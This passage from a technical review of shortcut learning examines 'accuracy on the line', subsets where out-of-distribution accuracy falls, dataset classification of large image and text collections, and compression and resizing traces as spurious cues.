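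Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the line but rarely off it. This pattern is called *accuracy on the line*. The clearest exception was Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which a model must detect breast cancer that has spread. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the hospitals in their training data, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%.

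Many researchers concluded from the line that harmful spurious correlations must be rare in practice. They reasoned that if a dataset contained a harmful shortcut, the models that used it most would score higher on familiar data and lower on shifted data, so the points would slope downwards, whereas they usually slope upwards. A related result seemed to support this conclusion. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared methods designed for shifted data on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the best of them.

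An upward slope, however, only compares models with one another. If all of them relied on the background to the same degree, they would all lose accuracy when it changed, but the better ones could still score higher than the rest, and the line would sit lower. Accuracy on the line can therefore occur even when every model shares a shortcut.

### How the choice of models can hide a downward slope

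The slope also depends on which models the researchers include. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked again at Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed and retrained just the last layer of each, with ten new seeds and for between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 ordinary models.

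They also trained 24,000 deliberately varied ones. For these they trained 24 last layers together, with a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features:

total loss = classification loss + λ × similarity of the layers' gradients

The gradient shows which features would alter the output if they changed slightly, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method pushes the layers to solve the same task in different ways.

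In most groups of models that shared a pretraining seed, longer training slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. The varied models covered a wider range, which made the negative relationship between the two accuracies obvious. In some groups, accuracy at the new hospital first rose with accuracy at the familiar ones and then fell, so the best model for the new hospital was not the one that scored highest on the held-out test.

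Teney and colleagues then showed how an earlier study could have missed this. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten groups together, the downward slopes disappeared and the points formed a vertical line, like one in a large comparison by Wenzel and colleagues. Selecting models by held-out accuracy has a similar effect, because it discards models that are slightly less accurate on familiar data but perform better on other data.

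| Pattern in the plot | How Teney and colleagues interpret it |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and better models are better on both test sets |
| Vertical line | Underspecification: equal familiar accuracy, unequal shifted accuracy |
| Low horizontal line | The shift is so severe that no model copes |
| No clear trend | Underspecification, with more variation in familiar accuracy |
| Falling line | Higher familiar accuracy comes at the expense of shifted accuracy |

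Wenzel and colleagues had found the first four patterns. Teney and colleagues found falling patterns on Camelyon17 and on four of five further datasets, where they used standard training methods instead of the one that forces models to differ. In one, models assigned the abstracts of scientific preprints to 172 categories, with training and test abstracts from different periods. Another was Waterbirds, where a falling pattern is less surprising because the dataset's makers built in the misleading backgrounds.

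Wrong labels can also reverse the relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) trained models on coloured digits in which colour was a spurious cue. With few wrong labels in the training data, the two accuracies rose together, but with many, they moved in opposite directions. The relationship stayed positive when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

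These experiments show that accuracy on shifted data can fall as held-out accuracy rises on real datasets, but they don't measure how often this happens. Teney and colleagues searched for such cases, and the ordinary models on Camelyon17 differed so little in held-out accuracy that some of the downward slopes are visible only on close inspection. Still, the cases they found are enough to undermine a general rule that held-out accuracy identifies the best model for shifted data.

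### Shifts that leave the cue in place

A test on new data exposes a shortcut only if the cue and the label occur together at a different rate than in the training data, and many shifts leave that rate unchanged. In the earlier pneumothorax example, treated patients have chest tubes in every hospital, so a model that relies on the tubes can pass a test at a new one.

Some arithmetic shows how large the change has to be. Suppose a new version of the cow model relies more on the background. It gains u points of accuracy on photographs where the background agrees with the label, and loses v points on the others. If the background agrees in a share p of the photographs, average accuracy changes by

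p · u − (1 − p) · v

which is positive as long as v/u is less than p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 in the familiar data, the new version wins the held-out test unless it loses more than 19 points for every point it gains. The shifted test sets a lower limit:

| Background agrees with the label in | Points the new version can lose per point gained and still win |
|---|---|
| 95% of photographs (familiar data) | 19 |
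| 90% | 9 |
| 80% | 4 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.11 |

The two tests rank the versions differently only when the loss per point gained falls between the two limits. If agreement falls to 90% in the shifted photographs, the loss must be between 9 and 19 points. A version that loses 5 points for every point it gains scores higher on both tests, so the plot slopes upwards even though the model relies more on a shortcut. If the correlation reverses, so that the background agrees in only 10% of photographs, almost any version that relies more on the shortcut in this way will score higher on the first test and lower on the second.

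*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives general conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. A related 2024 workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states such a condition more simply. In the shifted data, the correlation between the cue and the label must reverse or become much weaker relative to the noise. When the conditions hold, accuracy on the line disappears.

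Salaudeen and colleagues then examined the leading benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. They call these benchmarks *misspecified*, meaning that the benchmarks don't test what researchers use them to test. A model that uses every correlation in its training data can still do well on such a benchmark, which helps explain why ordinary training is hard to beat. *OoD Bench* (2022) had already separated datasets whose shift mainly adds variety, such as new kinds of image, from those in which the correlation between cue and label changes. Most research had concentrated on the first kind.

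Stanford HAI reports the resulting recommendation that researchers prioritize benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is reasonable for testing whether a method resists shortcuts. It would be circular for estimating how common harmful shortcuts are, because it would leave out the datasets on which shortcuts do little harm. The absence of a line also doesn't prove that a benchmark tests the right thing, since the points can also scatter when the shift is so severe that every model fails.

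Salaudeen and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, which are events, such as a pandemic, that change the relationship between cues and labels without any action by researchers. Such events would show what happens when a correlation actually changes, but only for the correlations that each event affected.

### Averages that hide failing subsets

Even if a shifted test set does contain examples with the cue reversed, they may be too few to affect the ranking of models. Suppose that the cue is reversed in 20% of the test examples, and that two models score as follows:

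| | Cue as in training (80% of examples) | Cue reversed (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 60% | 88.0% |
| Model B | 88% | 80% | 86.4% |

Model A has a higher average than B on the test, although it is wrong twice as often on the reversed examples. It scores 7 points higher than B where the cue holds and 20 points lower where the cue is reversed, so it loses about 2.9 points for each point gained. When the cue holds in 80% of the test examples, A has the higher average as long as that ratio is below 4. B would have the higher average if reversed examples made up more than 26% of the test. A also scores higher on familiar data. If 5% of the examples there have the cue reversed, A scores 93.3% and B 87.6%, so a plot of the two models' test accuracy against their accuracy on familiar data slopes upwards.

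In real test sets, nobody has marked the reversed examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, therefore developed a method, OODSelect, that searches for groups of examples on which the usual ranking of models turns around. They train between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and record which shifted examples each one classifies correctly. The method then looks for S examples on which accuracy is as negatively correlated as possible with accuracy on familiar data. Choosing the best set directly would take far too long, so each example j gets a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, and the method adjusts the weights to minimise

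correlation + λ(S − Σ sⱼ)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to the chosen size S. Salaudeen and colleagues select the examples with one set of models and measure the correlation with a different set, to guard against chance patterns.

The table shows the largest subsets on which the correlation was −0.3 or lower. On the full test sets, it was positive.

| Dataset | What differs in the test data | Size of test set | Largest subset | Share |
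|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, any finding or none | Hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Groups of people mentioned | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, one new hospital | Hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS, objects | Photograph collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, another new hospital | Hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife | Camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
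| PACS, objects | Sketches instead of photographs and paintings | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 for the full test set and −0.60 for the subset, which contained more than three quarters of the images. Such a large subset can differ this much from the full set because the correlation depends on differences between models, and the better models can have their largest advantage on the excluded images.

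The chest X-ray subset differed in the patients' sex and race, in certain conditions of the lung lining, and in how often support devices were present. Its share of images with no finding was almost the same, at 39% compared with 38% overall. The selected wildlife photographs included partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones more often showed the animal in the centre and in daylight, as in the training data.

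Salaudeen and colleagues also checked simpler explanations. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so OODSelect was not just selecting hard examples. Selecting with one family of network architectures and testing on another changed the strength of the correlation but not the conclusion.

Wrong labels in the test set are harder to exclude. Suppose a group of X-rays all have the wrong one of two labels, and two models would identify their true class 70% and 90% of the time. The models would then score 30% and 10%, so the better one would look worse. The check on the most misclassified examples doesn't rule this out, because examples that nearly every model gets wrong can't separate good models from bad ones. Testing a different set of models doesn't either, since they are all scored against the same labels.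 Wrong labels probably don't account for most of a subset as large as the one from the chest X-rays, but they could contribute to the negative correlation. Having doctors relabel a sample of the selected images would help settle the question.

The result also depends on how the models were trained. For models that connect images with text and were not trained specifically on these datasets, accuracy on the selected examples rose with accuracy on the familiar data (correlations of at least 0.62). Salaudeen and colleagues warn against reading this as robustness. Neither set is familiar to such models, or perhaps both are, since their training data may have included these public datasets.

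### What the trend still supports

There is still a strong case for accuracy on the line as a practical rule. The trend is very precise on several datasets, and the critics do not dispute those measurements. For anyone who cares about average accuracy and expects a shift like the ones in Miller and colleagues' table, the model with the best held-out score is usually the right choice. In the example above, that is model A, which is the right choice for average accuracy on that test set.

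The trend can also save labelling work. Where accuracy follows a line, the rate at which two models agree tends to follow a line with a similar slope. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses this to predict accuracy on shifted data. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so a hospital could run several models on its own unlabeled scans and estimate their average accuracy there. The estimate depends on how closely accuracy follows the line, so it could be far off on data like Camelyon17.

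Defenders can also point out that the critics have not estimated how often a developer who chooses by held-out accuracy ends up with the wrong model, only shown that it can happen. Teney and colleagues set out to find cases where accuracy on shifted data falls as held-out accuracy rises, and OODSelect picks its examples because the ranking of models reverses on them. Miller and colleagues claimed less than some later readers did, writing that it was unclear whether raising accuracy on familiar data is the best or only way to raise accuracy on shifted data.

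A more fundamental defence is that a correlation which holds across the whole shifted test set is not spurious. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this view to Wenzel and colleagues and respond with the example of gender and occupation, which are correlated in data from many places. A model that relies on this correlation can do well on average in every test while failing women and men in jobs less typical of their gender. Whether that failure counts against the model depends on which shifts and groups its designers require it to handle. Model B scores worse on average in both comparisons, but it is the better choice for a population in which more than 26% of cases have the cue reversed, or for a service that must work for the people in those cases.

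## Are large web-collected datasets less biased than small ones?

Developers now train general-purpose models on millions or billions of items from the web, partly in the hope that the variety will make these datasets less biased than earlier, smaller ones. Torralba and Efros gave this hope some support in 2011, when they observed that automatically gathered datasets fared better than manually collected ones. Other researchers have since applied a test from their paper to much larger datasets but disagree about what the results mean.

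### How dataset classification works

A dataset's bias is hard to measure by comparing it with the world because, as Torralba and Efros point out, the sample of the world would itself be a dataset and might also be biased. *Dataset classification* therefore compares datasets with one another. Researchers train a model to identify which of several datasets an image came from, then test it on new images. If the datasets were unbiased samples of the same world, no model could do better than guessing.

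For two datasets of equal size, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

1/2 + d/2

where d is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the datasets in how often any one kind of input occurs. Suppose 70% of the photographs in dataset A show outdoor scenes, compared with 40% in dataset B. Guessing A for every outdoor photograph and B for every other one is right for 70% of A and 60% of B, or 65% overall, so d is at least 0.30. It could be larger, because a better classifier might find other differences.

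If two datasets differ, at least one of them must also differ from the distribution the designers want a model to handle. If the datasets are a distance d apart, at least one is d/2 or more from any third distribution, including that target. The test cannot show which one.

### Twelve datasets in 2011

Torralba and Efros took 1,000 images from each of twelve datasets and trained linear classifiers on standard image descriptors to identify which dataset an image came from. The best one was right for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Part of this accuracy came from the datasets' different purposes, since some contained city scenes and others single objects. But when the researchers cropped the images to show only cars, a classifier still picked the right one of five datasets 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, for example,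 and ImageNet had many racing cars.

They also trained models to recognise objects in one dataset and tested them on others. They scored the models by average precision, which is 100% if the model ranks every image containing the object above every image without it. For cars, the average score was 53.4% when the training and test images came from the same dataset and 27.5% when they came from different ones. The score fell sharply for Caltech-101 (from 96.9% to 26.7%) but only slightly for PASCAL (from 35.2% to 32.6%).

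Some of these averages also reflect how hard each test set was. Models trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on average elsewhere, because two of the other datasets were very easy. Comparing different models on the same test set is safer. Using this kind of comparison, Torralba and Efros estimated that one LabelMe photograph of a car was only as useful as 0.26 PASCAL photographs for training a model to recognise cars in PASCAL.

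### Three web-scale datasets

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the classification test on three far larger collections. YFCC has 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr, CC has 12 million images with text from the wider internet, and DataComp has a billion from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a standard image network on a million images from each. The network correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

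Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4% on the same task, even with unlimited time to browse the labeled training images. A network with 7,000 parameters, a tiny fraction of the usual number, reached 72.4%.

As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate datasets. With 1,000 images per sample, the network memorised which image belonged to which sample, but on new images it was right only about 33% of the time. With 100,000 per sample, it could not fit even the training images. On the real datasets, accuracy on new images rose from 72.4% with 10,000 training images per dataset to 84.7% with a million. The network had therefore found patterns that distinguished the datasets.

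Liu and He tested how accurately a network could identify an image's source dataset, using every combination of three datasets from a group of six. Accuracy was above 80% in 16 of the 20 combinations. The other four all included both DataComp and LAION, which contain images from Common Crawl that were selected for closely matching their captions. Datasets collected in similar ways can therefore be harder to tell apart, but this may be because they share the same biases. Even though ImageNetV2 was an attempt to repeat the procedure behind ImageNet's validation images, a network could distinguish the two sets 81.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

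The rise from 39% to 84.7% does not show that datasets have become more biased, because the 2011 test had twelve possible answers instead of three and used much weaker classifiers. Accuracy also depends heavily on training. Liu and He's network scored only 43.2% when it was trained on 10,000 images per dataset with no random alterations to the images. Their experiment shows that large datasets still differ from one another, but finding out whether they differ less than small ones would require testing both with the same classifier and the same amount of training.

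### Which cues separate the datasets

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) studied what distinguishes YFCC, CC and DataComp. They converted the images into forms that keep only some of the information, then trained a new classifier on each form.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
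| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map showing the type of object at each point | 69.8% |
| Paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| Sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| Pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 33.3% |

These cues overlap. The sentence raises accuracy by about 30 points over guessing, the outlines by 40 and the average colour by 15. These gains add up to about 85 points, far more than the 49 points gained from the original image. The table therefore shows how much each cue raises accuracy on its own, but not how much a network uses that cue when given the whole image.

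The descriptions, written by an image-captioning model, are particularly informative because they contain no pixels. YFCC had more outdoor scenes and people, DataComp had more products on plain backgrounds and digital graphics, and CC had some of both. Zeng and colleagues trace these differences in subject matter to how the datasets were made. YFCC's images come from Flickr, where users often upload personal photographs and landscapes, while DataComp's makers selected images resembling those in ImageNet, which may have favoured pictures of single objects.

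### The resolution objection

Liu and He considered whether their network used traces of image processing instead of content. When they added noise, blurred the images or changed the colours, accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They also cropped every resized test image to 224 × 224 pixels, so the network could not directly use the image's original dimensions.

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, object that resizing leaves traces. Enlarging a small image requires filling in pixels, while shrinking a large one discards detail. Small images, around 100 pixels across, are most common in DataComp, while CC has the largest share of images around 640 pixels. A network could learn to recognise the traces of resizing and use them to infer which dataset an image came from.

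To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou gave 1,000 computer-generated textures with no recognisable content to networks trained on the real datasets. Three different networks assigned 75 to 83% of the textures to DataComp when they were originally 100 × 100 pixels, and 49 to 57% to CC when they were originally 640 × 640. Original size clearly affected the classifications, but the textures offered few other cues, so the test doesn't show how much size matters when an image also has content.

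Another experiment tested this more directly by shrinking every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarging it to 224 × 224, which makes the resizing traces more alike. This lowered accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%. Some of that drop may come from lost visible detail, and accuracy was still about twice chance level.

Saleknia and Sabokrou also trained networks only on the detail that resizing removes. These networks scored 88 to 89%, higher than networks trained on the original images. Resizing removes more detail from larger images, so the lost detail gives strong clues to an image's original size. But it also includes the edges of objects, and outlines alone reveal a good deal about the source. The result therefore doesn't show how much the networks relied on resizing traces and how much on content.

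Research on AI-generated images makes it more plausible that simple traces can identify an image's source. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports that a two-layer network was 98.8% accurate at identifying which of four image generators had made a picture. Such a small network probably recognises little of what a picture shows, and the same could be true of Liu and He's 7,000-parameter network.

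### Does clustering measure content?

Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a different measure of bias in content. They use DINOv2, an image model trained to represent different crops and sizes of an image similarly. They sort the images into three clusters by the similarity of their DINOv2 features, then match clusters to datasets in whichever way gives the highest accuracy. No classifier is trained on the dataset names. Accuracy was 47.0%, and they conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the bias.

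They also tested methods that do learn from the dataset names, again starting from DINOv2. In a separate control, they tried to distinguish DataComp images from copies that another model had enlarged and sharpened, which changed the resolution but not the content.

| Method | YFCC, CC or DataComp (guessing: 33.3%) | Original or enlarged copy (guessing: 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering | 47.0% | 50.0% |
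| Linear classifier on fixed features | 66.9% | 76.6% |
| Retraining the last stage of DINOv2 | 85.7% | 95.4% |

The linear classifier's 76.6% accuracy on the copies shows that DINOv2's features still contain traces of resolution, so its 66.9% on the three datasets can't be attributed entirely to content. Saleknia and Sabokrou consider it an advantage of clustering that it ignored the difference between originals and copies. But this also shows that clustering can miss a consistent difference in the features, so it might also miss differences in content.

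Suppose two datasets each contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, but every photograph in the first was taken indoors and every one in the second outdoors. If species affects the features more than setting does, sorting the images into two clusters will separate cats from dogs. Matching those clusters to the datasets gives 50% accuracy, although a rule based on setting would identify the dataset every time. Saleknia and Sabokrou tried between two and ten clusters, and agreement with the dataset names stayed low, but ten clusters are very few for web collections that cover thousands of subjects.

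The written descriptions are better evidence about content. They could still reflect resolution slightly, such as if captions of small images are less accurate, but this is unlikely to explain most of a 30-point gain over guessing. Resolution probably contributes to Liu and He's 84.7%, while differences in subject matter alone seem to be enough for an accuracy of roughly 64 to 66%. The rest could come from processing traces or from visual content that a short description leaves out.

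### When a trace becomes a shortcut

Like the scanner traces described earlier, traces of resizing can become a shortcut if they correlate with the label. If most pictures of mugs in a training set were small images from shopping sites and most pictures of mountains were large photographs from Flickr, a model could use these traces to tell mugs from mountains. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) reports that traces of cameras and compression affect how similar two images appear to a model, so these traces could become shortcuts in the same way.

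The X-rays in the pneumonia study could be identified by source, and so could those in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), where a network distinguished four public collections almost perfectly. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) studied what can happen when a scan's source is correlated with the diagnosis. They trained a classifier to find suspicious breast scans from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador, where it had an AUROC of 0.737. They then added abnormal scans from two outside datasets to the training data. All the normal scans still came from the Canadian programme, so a scan's source was a clue to the diagnosis, as in the COVID-19 collections.

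On the original Canadian test set, where this cue was useless, AUROC fell to between 0.620 and 0.644. Although the researchers had processed all the scans identically, another classifier using the same image features could identify each scan's source almost perfectly.

Shortcut learning would produce this result, but there are other possible causes. The outside scans mostly showed obvious disease, while screening cases are often subtle. Each training batch also contained a fixed number of abnormal scans, so adding outside ones meant including fewer Canadian ones. Adding normal scans from the outside sources would help isolate the effect of shortcut learning, but neither outside dataset has any.

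### The same test on web text

Models can also tell large text datasets apart, where image resolution cannot be the cue. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) tested this on datasets used to pretrain language models. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all come from Common Crawl, and their makers filtered and deduplicated the text in similar ways. A language model with 160 million parameters still identified which of the three a text came from 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. On the easier task of distinguishing C4 from FineWeb, it scored about 87%, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%.

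Formatting can help identify a text dataset, much as resolution can help identify an image dataset. DCLM-Baseline is very easy to recognise because the software that extracted its text from web pages often left blank lines between sentences. When Mansour and Heckel stripped the formatting from C4 and FineWeb, accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 87.4% to 72.4%. It fell only to 83.2% when another language model reworded the texts but kept their structure, and to 66.0% when the reworded texts had little formatting. Word frequencies alone gave 63.5%. As with images, several kinds of difference were each enough to beat the 50% expected from guessing.

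Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, found similar differences among seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots. Using only the users' messages, with known giveaways such as privacy placeholders removed, a classifier identified the right collection 53.3% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. When they matched pairs of collections on topic, what users wanted, how users followed up and length, accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% for guessing. These human-devised categories therefore did not capture most of what distinguished the collections.

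Combining sources helps, even without more data. Mansour and Heckel trained small language models on each of seven datasets and on an equal mixture of all seven, keeping the total amount of text the same. They measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual text. Each single-source model did best on its own dataset, and the mixture came second on every one. The mixture also did best on two outside benchmarks, though it only modestly beat the best single-source model (42.7 against 44.6 on one and 41.2 against 42.2 on the other).

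Liu and He found a similar result with six image datasets. When the total number of images was fixed, a model trained on a mixture of the datasets had the lowest average loss across the six. Collecting more images from the same source would not add the variety of a mixture.

### What dataset classification measures

Dataset classification measures how well a given classifier can tell which dataset an input came from. It doesn't use the task's labels, so it cannot detect whether a cue correlates with them. Suppose two research groups use the same method to collect photographs of cows and camels, and 90% of the animals in both collections appear on their usual background. No classifier could tell the collections apart, yet both would encourage a model to identify the animal by its background. Now suppose that the backgrounds in both collections are perfectly balanced between cows and camels,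 but the groups compress their files differently. A classifier might identify the source every time, although compression would not help distinguish cows from camels.

The test also does not measure unfairness to people. Mansour and Heckel originally called the differences "bias" but changed the term to "fingerprints" to avoid suggesting social bias.

High accuracy at telling datasets apart can still be a sign that models will transfer poorly between them. Across their conversation datasets, Suh and Chang found that the easier two were to tell apart, the more performance dropped when a model trained to imitate users in one was tested on the other. But individual pairs may not follow this pattern. In Mansour and Heckel's experiments, a classifier distinguished FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web text, from DCLM-Baseline 98.5% of the time and from FineWeb 78.1% of the time. Yet a model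 trained on DCLM-Baseline and one trained on FineWeb had the same perplexity on FineWeb-Edu, 28.9, compared with 23.7 for a model trained on FineWeb-Edu itself.

The performance loss from switching datasets can also depend on the direction of the switch, which a single classification score does not measure. On DCLM-Baseline, the model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a perplexity of 57.2, compared with 32.3 for the model trained on DCLM-Baseline. The gap between the two models was much smaller on FineWeb-Edu. To measure how much a difference between datasets affects performance, researchers have to train on one dataset and test on the other, as Torralba and Efros did with cars.

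## Why is bias hard to find in large uncurated data?

Dataset classification ignores the labels, so to find out whether a web collection encourages shortcuts, researchers have to search it for cues. Most of the audits described earlier started with one suspected cue and a dataset small enough to check by hand. Researchers rarely have either advantage with *uncurated data*, which programs gather automatically, usually from the web, with little or no human review of individual items.

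### Four obstacles

The most basic obstacle is that nobody has read all the data. Looking at each image in a billion-image collection for one second would take almost 32 years without a break. Reading a sample reveals common patterns but can miss rare ones. If a cue occurs in one item out of 10,000, a random sample of 5,000 items has only a 39% chance of containing it. A billion items would contain it about 100,000 times, which gives a model plenty of examples to learn from.

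Most possible cues also have no labels. A web image may come with a caption, but seldom with a record of its background or lighting. Photographs can carry some of this information in Exif tags, the settings that a camera stores in the image file. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) found such tags on only about 40 million of the roughly two billion captioned web images in Re-LAION-2B. For the other 98%, researchers can't simply look up which camera settings go with which subjects.

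Some cues are invisible. Even looking at every image would not reveal most of the traces of scanners, resizing or compression described earlier.

Finally, there are too many possible cues to list. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 50,000 × 49,999 / 2 ≈ 1.25 billion pairs of words and about 21 trillion sets of three. A full list would also have to include word order, length, formatting and writing style. Images don't have a fixed vocabulary to start from.

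### What a larger dataset makes easier

Size does help researchers who already suspect a particular cue. Suppose that half the reviews in a collection are positive, and that a certain word appears in n of them. If the word has nothing to do with the verdict, about half of those n reviews should be positive. The z-test for a proportion compares the observed share, p̂, with that expectation:

z = (p̂ − 0.5) / √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

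The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, and it shrinks as n grows. By convention, a result is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens by chance 5% of the time. If 51% of the reviews with the word are positive, the result depends entirely on how many there are:

| Reviews containing the word | z |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 |
| 100,000 | 6.3 |
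| 1,000,000 | 20 |

With 1,000 reviews, a deviation of one percentage point looks like noise. With a million, it is beyond reasonable doubt.

Researchers who don't know which cues to look for have to test many, and some will appear significant by chance. If they tested all 1.25 billion word pairs at the usual 5% threshold, about 62 million would appear significant even if none were related to the label. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the required z to about 6.6. A pair that deviates by one percentage point reaches that z after about 109,000 appearances. If the pair appears in one of every 10,000 reviews, reaching that count takes more than a billion reviews.

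A high z also does not mean that a cue matters much. A word that indicates the right label 51% of the time has log-odds of 0.04, compared with 2.20 for a cue that is right 90% of the time. As a dataset grows, more of these tiny deviations become statistically significant, so the list of confirmed correlations gets longer without showing which ones could do harm.

### Is every informative word a spurious cue?

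Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in tasks requiring language understanding, all correlations between single words and labels are spurious. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature of the input should carry information about the label. On this view, knowing that a review contains "good" should not change the probability that the review is positive, because the word can be part of praise ("really good") or criticism ("not good"), and telling which requires understanding it together with the rest of the text.

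Data that fit this description are very hard to collect, especially when people write the examples, because people have habits. Gardner and colleagues analyse a sampling process with such a bias and show that any amount of it makes statistically significant correlations more likely as the dataset grows. This is because, as the table above shows, z grows with the square root of n if the bias keeps the share at 51%. Collecting more data in the same way does not dilute the bias and eventually makes it show up in the test.

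The argument explains why large text datasets contain so many detectable correlations, but the assumption behind it is strong. Reviews with the word "excellent" probably are more often positive, whoever collects them. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, used a toy grammar to show that correlation is a poor guide to whether changing a word would change the label, in both directions:

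- A word can correlate with the label without affecting it. If a site's users happen to like thrillers, "detective" will appear mostly in positive reviews, but replacing it with "inspector" would not alter anyone's verdict.
- A word can affect the label without correlating with it. "Not" turns praise into criticism and criticism into praise, so it may be equally common in both, although deleting it often reverses the meaning.

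Eisenstein concludes that nearly all features correlate with labels, so identifying the correlations that threaten robustness requires knowledge of the subject. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) extends Gardner and colleagues' argument from single words to combinations of words. A model that can use single words can also use some interactions between them, so these should count as spurious too. Balancing a dataset word by word would leave those combinations in place. Yet if researchers treated ever longer phrases as spurious, they would eventually rule out the phrases that express the meaning. A statistical search can therefore list candidates, but researchers cannot tell from the data alone which of them are spurious.

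### Traces of cameras and compression

Stojnić and colleagues conducted the most thorough study so far of invisible cues in large image collections. They asked why image models are sensitive to the camera and compression traces that Ramos and colleagues had studied. They suspected that pictures of the same subject often come from similar cameras or go through similar processing, so the traces help a model predict the subject.

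To measure such correlations, they used Cramér's V, which shows how strongly two sets of categories are associated. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the association is as strong as possible:

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here n is the number of images and k is the number of categories in the variable with fewer. χ² adds up how far each combination's count is from the count expected if the two variables were unrelated. For two yes-or-no variables, V equals the absolute value of the phi coefficient used in the photoacoustic study.

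They first looked at JPEG compression, which has a quality setting and a setting for how much colour detail to keep. The association (V) between these settings and the class of the image was 0.047 in ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes, and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000. Both are weak. With two equally common classes and two equally common settings, a V of 0.067 would mean that 53% of one class and 47% of the other had a given setting. Part of each figure may be chance, because with this many classes, V would be roughly 0.03 for the smaller dataset and 0.04 for the larger one even if class and compression were unrelated. Adjusting for this leaves about 0.04 and 0.05, so the association is still slightly stronger in the larger dataset.

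Models trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to the traces than models trained on ImageNet-1k. But the two datasets also differ in size and content, so Stojnić and colleagues ran experiments in which they set the strength of the correlation.

They defined 22 compression settings and assigned one at random to each class in ImageNet-1k. Then they recompressed every image, using the setting assigned to its class with probability p and a random setting otherwise. The resulting V was about equal to p. With p = 0 the compression said nothing about the class, and with p = 100% it depended on the class alone. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and measured three things:

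- **How well the model's features identify the setting.** At p = 0, a simple classifier working from the features was close to guessing, and its accuracy rose with p.
- **How well the model recognises objects in ordinary photographs.** A weak correlation made no noticeable difference, but a strong one lowered accuracy. When the researchers recompressed the test images in the same way as the training images, accuracy rose with p instead, so a held-out test would have rewarded the shortcut.
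- **How far the traces distract the model.** The researchers classified each test image by finding the most similar labeled images. In one condition, only the images of the right class shared the test image's compression, and in the other, only the images of wrong classes did. The difference in accuracy between the two conditions grew with p.

The same pattern appeared with two other networks and with resizing instead of compression. Models trained on images with a compression cue also became better at identifying resizing and camera make, so they seem to have become sensitive to fine pixel-level detail in general.

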